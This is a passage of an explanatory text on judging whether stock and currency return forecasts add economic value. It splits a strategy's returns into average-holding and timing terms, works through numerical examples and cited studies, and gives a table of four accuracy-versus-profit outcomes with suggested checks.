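A forecast's accuracy doesn't determine its economic value. In Pollok's study, small improvements in variance forecasts led to economically significant gains for option portfolios. To test a return forecast's value, a researcher should run the same strategy twice, once with the model's forecasts and once with the naive ones. Both runs should use the same variance estimates, limits on holdings and trading-cost assumptions.

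They may still hold different amounts of stock on average. If $w_t$ is the share of savings in stocks and $r_t$ is the excess return, the average return from the strategy is

$$\overline{wr} = \bar w\,\bar r + \text{Cov}(w, r)$$

The first term is what the investor would have earned by holding her average position every month. The second is what she earned by holding more in good months than in bad ones, and only this part is market timing.

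Suppose the premium averages 0.6 per cent a month. An investor who uses the model holds an average of 120 per cent in stocks and earns 0.75 per cent a month, while one who uses the historical average holds 80 per cent and earns 0.50 per cent. If they had kept their holdings constant at those averages, they would have earned 0.72 and 0.48 per cent, so timing added 0.03 and 0.02 percentage points. The model's investor therefore earns 0.25 points more a month, of which 0.24 comes from holding more stocks and only 0.01 from better timing.

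This may explain one of Kilic's results. With 120 months of data and the Taylor-rule predictors, a strategy that traded all eight currencies had an annual Sharpe ratio of nearly 0.40. When Kilic added an intercept to the model, the returns were no longer significant. Kilic concluded that the model without an intercept had mostly followed each currency's average drift. That is plausible, but a model with an intercept can also follow the drift, and estimating the intercept adds noise. Splitting the returns into the two terms above would test this more directly.

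A strategy that bets on falls as well as rises should be compared with betting on a random direction. In Upadhyay's main test data, forecasts from Kronos had a small but significant rank correlation with the next day's return on the Nasdaq contract. Trading on the direction of the forecasts made 4,682 dollars after costs. Always betting on a rise made 13,587 dollars, but it involves much more exposure to the market. Upadhyay therefore also simulated 200 traders who chose the direction at random, and the luckiest 5 per cent made more than 16,219 dollars. If the traders' profits were roughly normally distributed, about three in ten made more than the model.

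Changing the investor's risk aversion is another useful check, as Welch and Goyal showed with two investors. The table compares a model that predicts returns, with a monthly R² of 0.5 per cent, with one that is only optimistic. The optimistic model forecasts a premium of 0.9 per cent every month, while the historical average is 0.4 per cent and the true premium is always 0.6 per cent. Monthly returns have a standard deviation of 4.2 per cent, and an investor using the optimistic model can hold at most 150 per cent in stocks. For the model that predicts returns, the table uses the constant-variance formula with no limits on stock holdings.

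| Risk aversion | Gain from the genuine predictor (per cent a year) | Gain from the optimist (per cent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.34 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −0.17 |

Only the optimist's gain changes sign as risk aversion changes, even though the forecast stays the same. A study with results only for a risk aversion of 2 would have shown a gain of 0.60 per cent a year for the optimist.

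### Four possible results

A model can be more or less accurate than the historical average, and it can make or lose money, so there are four possible results. Each has several explanations, and the table gives possible ways to tell them apart.

| Accuracy against the naive forecast | Economic value | What it may mean | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | Gains | The signal may be real. The researcher may also have chosen the best of many models or used information from later dates. | Run the whole procedure on placebo data, then test it on returns from after the researcher fixed the model. |
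| Wins | No gain | The forecast may help mostly when risk is high and holdings are small. Limits or trading costs may also have removed the profit. | Repeat the test before costs and with looser limits, and compare errors in calm and turbulent months. |
| Loses | Gains | The signal may be real but the forecasts too extreme. The strategy may also have held more stocks in a rising market or benefited from a change in risk. | Match average holdings and variance estimates, and vary risk aversion. If the gain survives, shrink the forecasts using past data only and test again. |
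| Loses | No gain | The predictor may be useless. It may also be real but hard to estimate, or it may have stopped working. | Use a Clark-West test to look for a signal and the cumulative error plot to see when the losses occurred. Then try a version with fewer estimated coefficients on new data. |
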